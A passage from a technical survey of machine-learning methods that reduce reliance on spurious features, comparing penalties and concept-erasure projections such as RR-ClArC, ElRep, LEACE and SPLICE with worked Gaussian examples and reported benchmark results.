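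−log [exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ))]

where τ is a constant and the sums run over all the positives and negatives. This loss falls as positives move towards the reference and negatives move away from it. With a waterbird on water as the reference, the positives would be waterbirds on land and the negatives would be landbirds on water.

The guarantee concerns one class at a time. Suppose that the head's weight matrix has a norm of at most B, that the loss changes by at most C₁ per unit change in the scores, and that the loss never exceeds C₂. Let d be the largest cross-group distance within the class, k the number of groups in the class and n the size of its smallest group. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

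worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B·C₁·d + C₂√(8 log(k/δ)/n)

The first term follows from the linear head. If two embeddings are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most B·d and their losses by at most B·C₁·d. Averaging over all pairs bounds the difference between the two groups' losses on the sample. The second term allows for the difference between the sample and the population.

A small gap does not by itself mean a low worst-group loss. An encoder that sends every image to the same point has a cross-group distance of zero, so both groups of a class have identical losses. But the classifier can only guess, so with two equally common classes it gets half the images wrong. The bound is useful only if the average loss is also low, which the cross-entropy term and the negatives are meant to ensure. The bound also does not compare different classes, so landbirds could have a much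 lower loss than waterbirds.

The bound is weak for small groups. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, so with δ = 0.05 the second term is 0.73·C₂. The gap can never exceed C₂, so the theorem guarantees little here even if d is zero. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the second term is 0.15·C₂. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so the theorem applies only if the loss is capped.

The proof of the bound also does not apply to the training set, because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the network to be chosen independently of the examples used to measure its loss. A network trained on those examples can memorise them and bring their embeddings together without doing the same for new images. Measuring d and the losses on held-out data would avoid this problem.

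The cross-group distance also includes ordinary scatter within each group. In the worked example, embeddings from two groups of the same class are 3.36 apart on average, and they would still be 1.77 apart if the background had no effect on them. With 2,048 coordinates and the same scatter in each, the two distances would be about 64.06 and 63.99, so the background would barely change d. Real embeddings need not scatter equally in every direction, but the bound penalises every difference between two embeddings, including differences that the head ignores. The core-only head in the worked example has no gap between backgrounds even though the embeddings are 3.36 apart on average.

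Zhang and colleagues' experiments show an imperfect association between distance and accuracy. On coloured digits, worst-group accuracy fell and the distance rose as they strengthened the correlation. They also varied how the method chooses positives and negatives. The next table gives the results on Waterbirds, with distances on the scale they report.

| How the method chose comparisons | Cross-group distance | Worst-group accuracy |
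|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6.02 | 88.5% |
| Negatives differ in class, any guessed attribute | 6.22 | 82.2% |
| Negatives share the guessed attribute, any class | 6.67 | 86.1% |
| Positives and negatives chosen by class alone | 6.93 | 62.3% |

The full method had the smallest distance and the highest accuracy. But the third variant was more accurate than the second despite a larger distance. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the third variant's embeddings had much less mutual information with the background, so worst-group accuracy depends on more than distance.

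The full method came close to GroupDRO, which scored 89.9% in the same comparison, without using group labels for training. However, the method depends on good guesses of the attribute. On a version of ColorMNIST, replacing a quarter of the true attribute labels with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 80.6% to 53.2%.

### Penalising the gradient along a concept vector

A more direct approach is to measure how much the output changes when the embedding moves along the spurious direction, and penalise that change. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, do this with a method called RR-ClArC. They begin with a concept activation vector v, a direction in one layer's activations that represents a concept such as "the person is wearing a collar". With a as the activations at that layer and f as the rest of the network, they add the penalty

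L(x) = (∇f(a)·v)²

The gradient ∇f(a) measures how fast the output changes with each activation, and its inner product with v is the rate of change along the concept direction. The penalty is zero when a very small step along v leaves the output unchanged.

For a linear head, f(a) = β·a + b. The gradient is then β for every input, so

L = (β·v)²

If v is the spurious direction Ds, the penalty is the square of the numerator of the spurious alignment s = β·Ds/σ. This square is smallest when the alignment is zero, so the penalty does not push the head's alignment past zero.

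However, the penalty does not divide by σ. Halving all the weights and the constant b cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. In the worked example, the heads (2, 3) and (1, 1.5) have penalties of 81 and 20.25, but the same 75.6% error on the rare groups. The classification loss has to prevent the head from reducing the penalty by simply shrinking its weights and b.

Dreyer and colleagues support the penalty with experiments rather than a theorem about worst-group error, but the Gaussian model gives an answer for a simple case. Suppose we fit the head by least squares and add λ(β·Ds)² to the average squared error. The head becomes

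β ∝ (S + p(1 − p)DsDsᵀ + λDsDsᵀ)⁻¹ (Dc + (2p − 1)Ds)

The penalty has the same effect as adding random variation to the background within each class, which makes the background a less reliable signal. In the worked example at p = 0.95, worst-group error falls from 62% without the penalty to 46% with λ = 0.1, 21% with λ = 1 and 16% with λ = 10. This result relies on Ds being perpendicular to Dc and on the scatter being equal in all directions.

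When several nonlinear layers follow the chosen one, a small gradient guarantees less, because it describes only the effect of very small steps from the training activations. The gradient could be zero at all of those points and the network's output could still change after a full step from one background to the other.

Dreyer and colleagues also have to freeze the chosen layer and all the layers before it. Otherwise, the concept might move to a new direction while the penalty continued to act on the old one. RR-ClArC is therefore a way to correct a trained network rather than to train an encoder.

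With several classes, the penalty applies to a sum of the class scores weighted by m. Choosing m to select one class makes the correction specific to that class. In one experiment, a timestamp had become a cue for "tench", a kind of fish. Only the tench score was penalised, so the network could still use similar features for "digital clock".

Dreyer and colleagues found that, for correcting all classes, random weights of +1 and −1 worked better than setting every weight to 1. This may be because equal weights let the classes cancel. If two classes in a linear head have weight vectors β and −β, the vectors sum to zero, so the penalty is zero however strongly the classifier uses the concept. With random signs, the average penalty is the sum of (βₖ·v)² over the classes k, whose terms can't cancel because none is negative.

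That sum is stricter than a classifier needs, because adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change any prediction. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) penalises only the differences between classes. For each spurious concept, it takes the inner product of each class weight with the concept and penalises its squared difference from the average across classes. Its experiments removed the minority groups completely, a setting in which GroupDRO does no better than ERM.

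Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC with three image networks on four datasets, including skin lesions and X-rays of hands. In all twelve combinations, it had the highest or joint highest accuracy on images containing the misleading cue. With a VGG-16 network on skin lesions, accuracy on these images rose from 34.9% to 57.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.2% to 74.3%. The penalty so reduces reliance on a known cue, but these figures are not worst-group accuracies, because each test set mixes several classes.

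### Penalties that name no direction

All of these methods use some information about the cue, even if it is only a guess. A penalty without that information has to treat directions according to a general property, such as their size.

Ordinary ridge regression has a guarantee like that of anchor regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that if independent noise with variance up to γ is added to every input coordinate in the test data, the worst-case squared error equals the training error plus γ|β|². The ridge penalty therefore protects against small random noise in every coordinate, but not against the reversal of one particular correlation. In the worked example, a very heavy ridge penalty worsened performance on the worst group.

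ElRep, introduced by Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, penalises the embeddings rather than the head's weights. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of a set of examples. The objective is

classification loss + λ₁‖H‖* + λ₂‖H‖F²

The nuclear norm ‖H‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the embeddings extend along different perpendicular directions. The squared Frobenius norm ‖H‖F² is the sum of the squared singular values. Penalising the nuclear norm tends to remove weak directions completely, while penalising the squared Frobenius norm mainly shrinks strong ones. Wen and colleagues hope that the nuclear norm penalty will remove spurious features and that the Frobenius penalty will stop it from also removing useful features that are correlated with each other.

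They prove two results, both for linear regression with penalties on the weights. The first bounds the extra prediction error on the training distribution. With n examples from each of T training domains, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√(nT), which supports their claim that the penalty does little harm to ordinary performance. They leave analysing performance under a shift to future work, so the theorem gives no bound on worst-group error. The worked example showed that good average performance does not imply such a bound.

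Their second result concerns two features with correlation ρ and positive least-squares weights, θ₁ < θ₂. A penalty on the absolute weights alone drops the weaker feature once λ₁ reaches (1 + ρ)θ₁. Adding the squared penalty raises this threshold to

[(1 + λ₂ − ρ²)θ₁ + λ₂ρθ₂] / (1 + λ₂ − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, the threshold rises from 1.90 to 2.72, so the combined penalty keeps both features over a wider range of λ₁. But the result applies to any two correlated features, even if one is spurious.

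In Wen and colleagues' simulation, the absolute penalty alone set 49% of the useful coefficients and 68% of the spurious ones to zero. The combined penalty set 35% and 56% to zero, so it kept more of both. Average squared error under a shift was 11.8 with the combined penalty and 12.8 with the absolute penalty alone, but the standard errors were about 4.

Removing weak directions is also risky, because the spurious feature is often the strong one. At p = 0.95 in the worked example, the embeddings vary most along (0.54, 0.84), which leans towards the background. If a low-rank penalty removed the perpendicular direction, the only remaining head would have a worst-group error of 77%, and retraining it could not lower that error without making the common groups worse. The example exaggerates what ElRep does, since ElRep's classification loss also helps decide which directions survive. ElRep did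 improve worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmarks. But *Self supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (2024) reports the same danger in real networks, where spurious correlations create a bias towards embeddings with fewer effective dimensions and a rank penalty can amplify it.

Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*. In self-supervised learning, where an encoder learns from unlabelled images, they find that failures are associated with an early reliance on the strongest directions in the embeddings. Their penalty encourages the embeddings to vary equally in all directions, so that weaker features are also represented. They report consistent gains in robustness with two common training methods, SimCLR and SimSiam.

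The two approaches may both help because they act at different stages. ElRep trains with class labels, which push the network to keep useful directions. A self-supervised encoder has no labels and may never learn a weak core feature unless its training encourages varied features.

A head still uses the background after the embeddings are rescaled to vary equally in all directions. In the worked example, this rescaling cancels the harm from a heavy ridge penalty, so worst-group error stays at 62% instead of rising to 73%. The remaining error comes from the correlation in the training data, which rescaling does not change.

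*Regulating Internal Alignment Flows for Robust Learning Under Spurious Correlations* (Dwivedi, Kalagond and colleagues, 2026) penalises individual weights. Its method, Alignment-Gated Suppression, estimates how much each embedding coordinate contributes to the score of the correct class, counting confident predictions more heavily. It then repeatedly shrinks the weights of the coordinates that contribute most, by default the top 20% for each class. Dwivedi and colleagues prove that this increases the margin on worst-group examples, apart from a small correction, if the coordinates whose weights it shrinks carry the spurious feature.

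The main thing to establish is whether that condition holds. In the worked example at p = 0.95, the background contributes an average of 2.6 to a waterbird's score and the core feature contributes 2.0, so the method would shrink the background weight first. If Dc were (4, 0), the core feature would contribute 8.0 and the method would shrink the core weight instead. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can suppress useful features when these dominate the network's confidence. On Waterbirds, it reached 80.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 63.7% for ERM.

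### Comparison of the guarantees

| Method | What it needs to know | What it penalises | Theoretical result or other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression | An outside variable, recorded in the training data | The part of the residual that this variable explains | Loss equals worst-case squared error over bounded shifts in a linear system |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Class labels and a guess of the spurious attribute | Distance between same-class embeddings with different guessed attributes, through a contrastive loss | Upper bound on the gap between worst-group and average loss within a class |
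| RR-ClArC | A concept vector, computed from examples labelled for the concept | Squared rate of change of the output along the vector | Experiments on images containing known cues |
| ElRep | Class labels | Nuclear and Frobenius norms of the embeddings | In linear regression, a bound on training-distribution error and a result on keeping correlated features |
| Spectral regularisation | Nothing beyond unlabelled inputs | Unequal variation across embedding directions | Experiments with SimCLR and SimSiam |
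| Alignment-Gated Suppression | Class labels | Weights that contribute most to confident, correct scores | Larger worst-group margin if those weights carry the spurious feature |

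## How does projecting a direction out differ from penalising it?

A penalty raises the training loss when the head uses a direction, whereas a projection deletes that direction from every embedding. With a frozen encoder and a newly fitted head, the projection gives the same classifier as an infinitely strong penalty.

### Projection as an infinite penalty

To delete a direction v from an embedding h, we subtract the part of h that lies along v:

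Ph = h − v(v·h)/|v|²

The matrix that projects out a direction v is P = I − vvᵀ/|v|². It is an orthogonal projection because it moves each embedding at right angles to the subspace where it lands. To project out several directions at once, we find perpendicular unit vectors with the same span, make them the columns of a matrix V, and use P = I − VVᵀ.

A head with weights β gives the projected embedding the score β·(Ph). Because P is symmetric, this equals (Pβ)·h, where Pβ is β without its component along v. Refitting a head on the projected embeddings is therefore equivalent to fitting one on the original embeddings under the constraint β·v = 0.

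The penalised head minimises L(β) + λ(β·v)², where L is the average classification loss. Let L₀ be the lowest loss of any head with β·v = 0. That head pays no penalty, so the penalised minimum cannot exceed L₀. Since L is never negative,

(β·v)² ≤ L₀/λ

With two classes and cross-entropy, L₀ is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is the loss of a head whose weights are all zero. A λ of 100 therefore keeps |β·v| below 0.084. As λ grows, β·v goes to zero and the penalised head approaches the projected one.

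In the Gaussian worked example at p = 0.95, a penalty with λ = 10 leaves a background weight of 0.03. Projection sets it to exactly zero, which gives the core-only head.

This argument assumes that the loss has a minimum. If a head can separate the training classes perfectly, cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. If the classes are still separable after deleting v, any positive λ eventually has the same effect as an infinite λ, because the sum of the cross-entropy and the penalty can approach zero only if β·v does too.

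The equivalence no longer holds when the encoder is also training. The penalty (β·Ds)² can then fall because the head reduces its weight on the spurious direction or because the encoder shrinks the difference Ds between backgrounds. A fixed projection encourages neither change, and an encoder trained with the projection in place could move background information into the remaining coordinates. Dreyer and colleagues freeze the layers up to the penalised one for a similar reason.

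The two methods also differ when nonlinear layers follow the chosen layer. A gradient penalty then limits the effect of only very small steps along v. With projection, a step of any size along v leaves the output unchanged, because P maps the embedding to the same point before and after the step.

### Linear guardedness

Most projection methods come from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove an attribute such as gender from embeddings. Its usual goal is linear guardedness. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define this as the property that no linear predictor of the attribute z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. They prove that it holds exactly when

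Cov(h, z) = 0

For an attribute with two values, this means that the mean embedding is the same for both.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, replacing every embedding by the mean for its attribute value cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If these means are all equal, the predictor gives the same output for every replaced embedding, so its loss on the original embeddings can't be lower than that of the best constant predictor. For the other half, when the means differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the best constant predictor is not zero, so some linear predictor does better.

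The guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose the coordinate is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest for one attribute value, and −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest for the other. Both means are zero, but the sign of the coordinate identifies the attribute 90% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its best fit is a constant.

The guarantee also applies only to linear predictors and to the data used to compute the projection. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the guarantee with 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and four image encoders. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After erasure with LEACE, linear predictors of the erased attribute averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, while small neural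 networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. The linear predictors beat chance on new images because of estimation error, which grows with the ratio of embedding coordinates to examples. The information that only nonlinear predictors can recover matters less when the projection is just before a linear head than when it is in an earlier layer.

### Building the projection

For any linear map P, Cov(Ph, z) = P Cov(h, z). Linear guardedness therefore requires only that Cov(h, z) lie in the kernel of P, which does not determine the range of P.

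With a two-valued attribute, k = Cov(h, z) is a single vector that points along the difference between the two attribute means. Every projection that deletes only this direction has the form

P = I − kuᵀ/(u·k)

for some vector u with u·k ≠ 0. The kernel consists of the multiples of k, and the range is the set of vectors perpendicular to u. If u is parallel to k, the projection is orthogonal. Otherwise it is oblique: it still moves each embedding along k, but to a subspace that is not at right angles to k.

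Mean projection uses u = k. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends it to attributes with more than two values by projecting out the directions along which the embeddings covary with the attribute. For a two-valued attribute, the two methods are identical.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), starts from a classifier instead. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then projects the embeddings orthogonally to its weights w. The rounds continue until no linear classifier can recover the attribute, and the final map is the product of all the projections. One round is usually not enough because w generally differs from k, so projecting out w leaves part of k behind. For example, a least-squares classifier has w = Σ⁻¹k, where Σ is the overall covariance matrix of the embeddings.

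Each round of INLP deletes more directions, and the total can become large. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional embeddings. INLP deleted 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared a single mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word embeddings. The single projection guarded gender about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test for biased word associations, but most of its effects appeared after it had already achieved linear guarding. According to the paper, the extra rounds were therefore unlikely to be removing subtler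 forms of bias.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the range that changes the embeddings least. For embeddings with mean zero, it solves

minimise E|Ph − h|² subject to P Cov(h, z) = 0

The solution is

P = I − W⁺QW

where W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), which rescales the embeddings to have equal variance in all directions, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W Cov(h, z). The method therefore whitens the embeddings, finds the part correlated with the attribute, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. If the mean is not zero, the map also needs a constant, E[h] − P E[h], to preserve the mean. When Σ is singular, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

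For a two-valued attribute, the formula simplifies to u = Σ⁻¹k, which is also the weight vector that INLP would delete in its first round if it used a least-squares classifier. Both methods project the embeddings onto the same subspace, but INLP moves them along Σ⁻¹k and LEACE moves them along k.

If the embeddings are white, Σ is the identity and LEACE reduces to mean projection. Steering edits a model's activations along a concept vector, and *MidSteer* (2026) similarly proves that deleting a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE when the activations are centred and white.

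LEACE does not use the class label. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint that protects the covariance between the embeddings and the class y. Their method, SPLICE, solves

minimise E|Ph − h|² subject to P Cov(h, z) = 0 and P Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

(Holstege and colleagues renamed the method SPLINCE for its publication at NeurIPS 2025.) The solution is

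P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the space of vectors perpendicular to W Cov(h, z). The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by W Cov(h, y) and the vectors perpendicular to both W Cov(h, y) and W Cov(h, z).

With two classes and a two-valued attribute, let r = Cov(h, y). The formula then has the same form as before, with

u = Σ⁻¹[k − r(kᵀΣ⁻¹r)/(rᵀΣ⁻¹r)]

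The projection P leaves r unchanged because u·r = 0. If k and r are parallel, no solution exists, because P would have to both delete and preserve the same direction. SPLICE and LEACE are the same when k and r are perpendicular after whitening.

### A two-dimensional example

Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let z be +1 for water and −1 for land. Each value is equally common, and bird and background match in 80% of images, so the covariance between y and z is 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the embedding be exactly h = (y, z), with no noise. Then

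k = Cov(h, z) = (0.6, 1)

r = Cov(h, y) = (1, 0.6)

All three one-step methods delete k, whose first coordinate is nonzero because waterbirds are more common on water. In the table, t = y − 0.6z.

| Method | u | Projected embedding | Mean squared change | Covariance with class | Score from a frozen head (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection or SAL | (0.6, 1) | t × (0.74, −0.44) | 1.53 | (0.47, −0.28) | −0.15t |
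| LEACE | (0, 1) | t × (1, 0) | 1.36 | (0.64, 0) | 1.00t |
| SPLICE | (−0.6, 1) | t × (1.56, 0.94) | 2.13 | (1, 0.6) | 3.44t |

The projections place the embeddings on three different lines, but the position along each line depends only on t. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on the projection's line, but LEACE changes the embeddings less because its line lies closer to the data overall. SPLICE changes them most because it stretches t to restore the original covariance with the class.

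By contrast, INLP's first classifier for the background has weights (0, 1), since the second coordinate is the background itself. Deleting that direction leaves (y, 0), which is enough to identify every bird correctly. But y still predicts the background with 80% accuracy, so a second round deletes y too and leaves (0, 0).

### The same kernel gives the same predictions

Holstege and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that a projection's range does not affect the predictions of a head refitted without regularisation. If projections P and P′ have the same kernel, and the loss depends on the weights only through the scores and has a unique minimiser, the two refitted heads give identical predictions for every input.

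The reason is that either projected embedding determines the other. P′h differs from h only by a vector in the kernel, which P deletes, so P(P′h) = Ph. For any weights θ, it follows that

θ·(Ph) = (Pᵀθ)·(P′h)

A linear head can therefore compute exactly the same scores from Ph as from P′h, so fitting the head on either one gives the same result. In the two-dimensional example, all three methods leave the head with t.

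For a two-valued attribute, mean projection, SAL, LEACE, SPLICE and an infinite penalty on (β·k)² are interchangeable when the refit has no other regularisation. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues found nearly this result: linear predictors retrained after SPLICE and after LEACE differed by at most 0.009.

### Which direction belongs in the kernel?

The theorem makes the kernel the important choice, and k is generally not the spurious direction Ds. The spurious direction compares backgrounds within one class, while k compares all images on water with all images on land. In the Gaussian model, with y and z coded as ±1 and p as the share of each class on its usual background,

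k = [Ds + (2p − 1)Dc]/2

If the groups are balanced, k has no core part and points along Ds. With a strong correlation, k also contains much of the core direction.

In the Gaussian worked example at p = 0.95, k points along (1.8, 3). Deleting k leaves only heads proportional to (5, −3), which count a water background as evidence for a landbird. The resulting error is 47% in the common groups and 5% in the rare ones. Linear guardedness therefore cuts worst-group error only from 62% to 47%, whereas deleting the within-class direction, Ds = (0, 3), gives an error of 15.9% in every group.

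He and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict. When class and attribute are associated, no embedding that keeps a linear class signal can be linearly guarded both overall and within each class. If waterbirds score higher than landbirds and most waterbirds are on water, images on water will tend to have a higher average score than images on land. To make the two averages equal, the head must lower the scores of birds on water relative to birds of the same class on land.

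Chest X-rays show the effect in real embeddings. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which treats that condition. A tube was present in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung but only 170 of the other 16,041. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. An alternative, TC-LEACE, deletes the covariance with the attribute within each class, and AUROC fell only to 0.865.

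In the Gaussian model, the within-class covariance is parallel to Ds in both classes, so TC-LEACE removes exactly the spurious direction. The method needs enough examples in every group to estimate that direction. On the CelebA pairs, it improved on LEACE mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated.

Belrose and colleagues saw a related problem when they removed gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. For each profession, they compared the shares of men and women whose profession was correctly recognised. Erasure reduced the typical gap between these shares from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. This gap within professions remained even though the erased embeddings had no linear relationship with gender overall.

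Other methods use a different kernel, for example by estimating the spurious and core subspaces jointly or by recovering features whose relationship to the class is stable. Holstege and colleagues point out that changing the kernel to keep more task information generally loses linear guardedness.

### When does the range matter?

The range matters when the head is refitted with regularisation, because a penalty on the weights depends on the scale of the embeddings. In the two-dimensional example, producing a score of t requires weights with a squared length of 1.36 after mean projection, 1.00 after LEACE and 0.30 after SPLICE, so a ridge penalty discourages using t least after SPLICE. With only one number left, this changes the size of the scores but not their signs. With many coordinates, it can change how much weight the head gives to the class signal relative to everything else.

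Projecting out a direction v orthogonally and refitting the head with a ridge penalty gives the same head as combining that ridge penalty with an infinite penalty on v. After the projection, any weight along v would increase the ridge penalty without changing any score, so the refitted head has none. Oblique projections generally give a different head.

Holstege and colleagues tested regularised refitting on two tasks. In the first, they fine-tuned BERT to decide whether a biography from the Bias in Bios dataset described a professor, then removed gender from its final embeddings. In the second, they fine-tuned a multilingual encoder to detect toxic comments in English, German and French, then removed the language. In each case they:

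1. built training sets of equal class sizes, with different strengths of correlation between class and attribute;
2. applied SAL, LEACE or SPLICE to the embeddings;
3. refitted a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, tuned on validation data;
4. measured accuracy on a test set with no correlation between class and attribute.

As the correlation rose, the methods' worst-group accuracies diverged, and SPLICE's was the highest. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE keeps 64% of the original covariance between class and first coordinate when bird and background match in 80% of images, but only 19% when they match in 95%. SPLICE preserves all of it unless the correlation is perfect, so its advantage under a weight penalty should be largest when the correlation is strong.

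The differences vanished as the penalty on the weights became weaker, as the theorem implies. All three methods leave the head with the same linear information, so SPLICE's gain came from the scale of the class signal. Holstege and colleagues also found no gap between the methods after refitting on all 28 professions in Bias in Bios.

A projection's range has a more direct effect when the head stays frozen. The last column of the two-dimensional table uses a head with weights (1, 2), which relies mostly on the background. After mean projection, the head's score is −0.15t and every prediction is wrong, whereas every prediction is right after LEACE or SPLICE. All three projections have the same kernel, so they differ only in range, and refitting the head would remove the difference in predictions.

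Large language models are the main practical case, because refitting the final layer often takes too much compute. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B without retraining the model. They measured the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. This rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. SAL's result is worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only word frequencies. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the figure at 0.69.

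Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique projections can lengthen embeddings. In some early experiments with LEACE, the embeddings grew until the network produced invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE increased the total variance. The average still removes all covariance with the attribute, because both matrices do.

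Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from Llama models while keeping correlated factual information about gender, again with the final layer frozen. They used a coefficient to measure how strongly the output depends on the factual information. The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows:

| Projection | Factual coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | 15.71 |
| SAL | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 12.14 |
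| SPLICE | 24.27 |

SAL removed most of the dependence on factual gender, and LEACE kept about three quarters of it. SPLICE increased that dependence by more than half, so it did not simply preserve the model's original behaviour.

The two-dimensional example suggests a reason. The frozen head (1, 2) gives the score y + 2z before SPLICE and 3.44y − 2.06z after it. The constraint keeps the score's covariance with y at 2.2, but part of the original covariance came through z, which is correlated with y. Once SPLICE removes the score's covariance with z, the coefficient on y must grow to keep the covariance with y at 2.2, and the coefficient on z becomes negative. The same thing could happen in Llama if stereotyped and factual gender are positively correlated.

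Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE is the smallest edit that satisfies both of its constraints. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the information useful for the task lies in the directions that covary with the class label. Based on experiments rather than a theorem, they expect SPLICE to outperform LEACE and SAL for regularised refits and frozen heads.

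## How is the spurious direction found, and what labels does it take?

Penalties and projections both need an estimate of the spurious direction, and even a small error in the estimate hurts worst-group accuracy. In the worked example with Dc = (2, 0) and Ds = (0, 3), projecting out Ds exactly and refitting the head gives a worst-group error of 16%. If the estimate tilts 10 degrees towards the core direction, the error rises to 23%, and at 30 degrees it reaches 45%. Methods for estimating the direction accurately differ mainly in the labels they use. Some need class and spurious-attribute labels for every training example, while others need no attribute labels.

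### Group means and probes

With full group labels, the simplest way to estimate the direction is to follow its definition, averaging the embeddings in each group and subtracting the averages. A common alternative is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding, and use its weight vector as the direction. The two methods can give different directions even when the groups are balanced.

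Suppose that within each group both coordinates have unit variance and their covariance is 0.5, giving a covariance matrix S. The backgrounds still differ only in the second coordinate, so the difference in means, Ds, is (0, 3). A least-squares probe trained on landbirds alone, with equal numbers on land and water, has weights proportional to S⁻¹Ds, which points along (−1, 2). The first coordinate gets a negative weight because it shares noise with the second, and subtracting that noise makes the background easier to predict.

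The probe's weights detect the background best, but worst-group error depends on β·Ds, how far the background moves the score. Deleting (0, 3) leaves the head (1, 0), whose score the background does not move, and the worst-group error is 16%. Deleting (−1, 2) leaves the head (2, 1), whose score the background still moves, and the error is 43%.

Correlation between class and attribute adds a different error. If most cows stand on grass, a probe for grass can use the cow's horns. In the original worked example, where the scatter is equal in all directions, a least-squares probe for the background trained on all the images at p = 0.95 has weights (1.51, 3), so it puts about half as much weight on the bird as on the background. Projecting out this vector leaves a head with a 41% error in the common groups. The remedy is to compare means within a class, as it is for k, the overall difference between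 images on water and images on land.

The within-class difference can be noisy because it relies on the mean of a rare group. Suppose an embedding has 2,048 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and the true difference has length 3. With the 184 landbirds on water and 3,498 on land in Waterbirds, sampling error adds a random vector of length about 3.4. Deleting the estimated direction would then leave about 75% of the true difference. With 300 coordinates, it would leave about 40%. Real embeddings vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they explain why several methods reduce the dimension first.

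SCER uses differences between group means, and Park and colleagues take the absolute value of each coordinate of these differences. This prevents the differences from cancelling when SCER averages them over classes, but it can change the direction. If the background raises one coordinate by 3 and lowers another by 3, the true difference is (3, −3) and the absolute version is (3, 3), which is perpendicular to it. Penalising alignment with (3, 3) would then do nothing about the background. The definition is harmless only if the coordinates all rise or all fall together, or if the encoder changes during training so that they do.

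### Joint subspace estimation

A spurious attribute may occupy several directions, and a single difference in means gives only one. INLP finds more by training probes in succession, but it tends to remove the class signal too. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the spurious and task directions together, so that each is assigned a separate part of the embedding.

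Their method, JSE, fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the attribute with weights w_s and one for the class with weights w_c:

minimise loss(attribute, w_s) + loss(class, w_c) subject to w_s·w_c = 0

The constraint makes the attribute's probe less likely to use the class signal, because the class probe would then lose part of that signal. Replacing the logistic losses with squared error makes the effect easy to calculate. In the worked example at p = 0.95, the spurious direction from the joint fit is 10 degrees from the true one, and the remaining head has a worst-group error of 23%, compared with 41% for the single probe. The fit is not exact because the background is the clearer signal, so tilting the class probe towards the background lowers its loss by more than tilting the background probe away raises the background probe's loss.

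To find whole subspaces, JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops:

1. Fit the pair of directions.
2. If w_c passes the tests for a task direction, project it out and refit. Continue until no further task direction passes.
3. Test the current w_s. If it passes as a spurious direction, add it to the spurious subspace, restore the task directions and start again without the spurious directions found so far.
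4. Stop when w_s fails. Project the spurious subspace out of the original embeddings and fit a new head.

To count as spurious, a direction must pass two tests: it must predict the attribute better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the class. INLP uses only the first test. Both tests compare cross-entropy losses with a t-statistic, usually on validation data and at the 5% level. They weight the four groups equally because, when the attribute and class are strongly correlated, a background direction also predicts the class well on average. When Holstege and colleagues used a simple average on Waterbirds instead, accuracy fell at high correlations.

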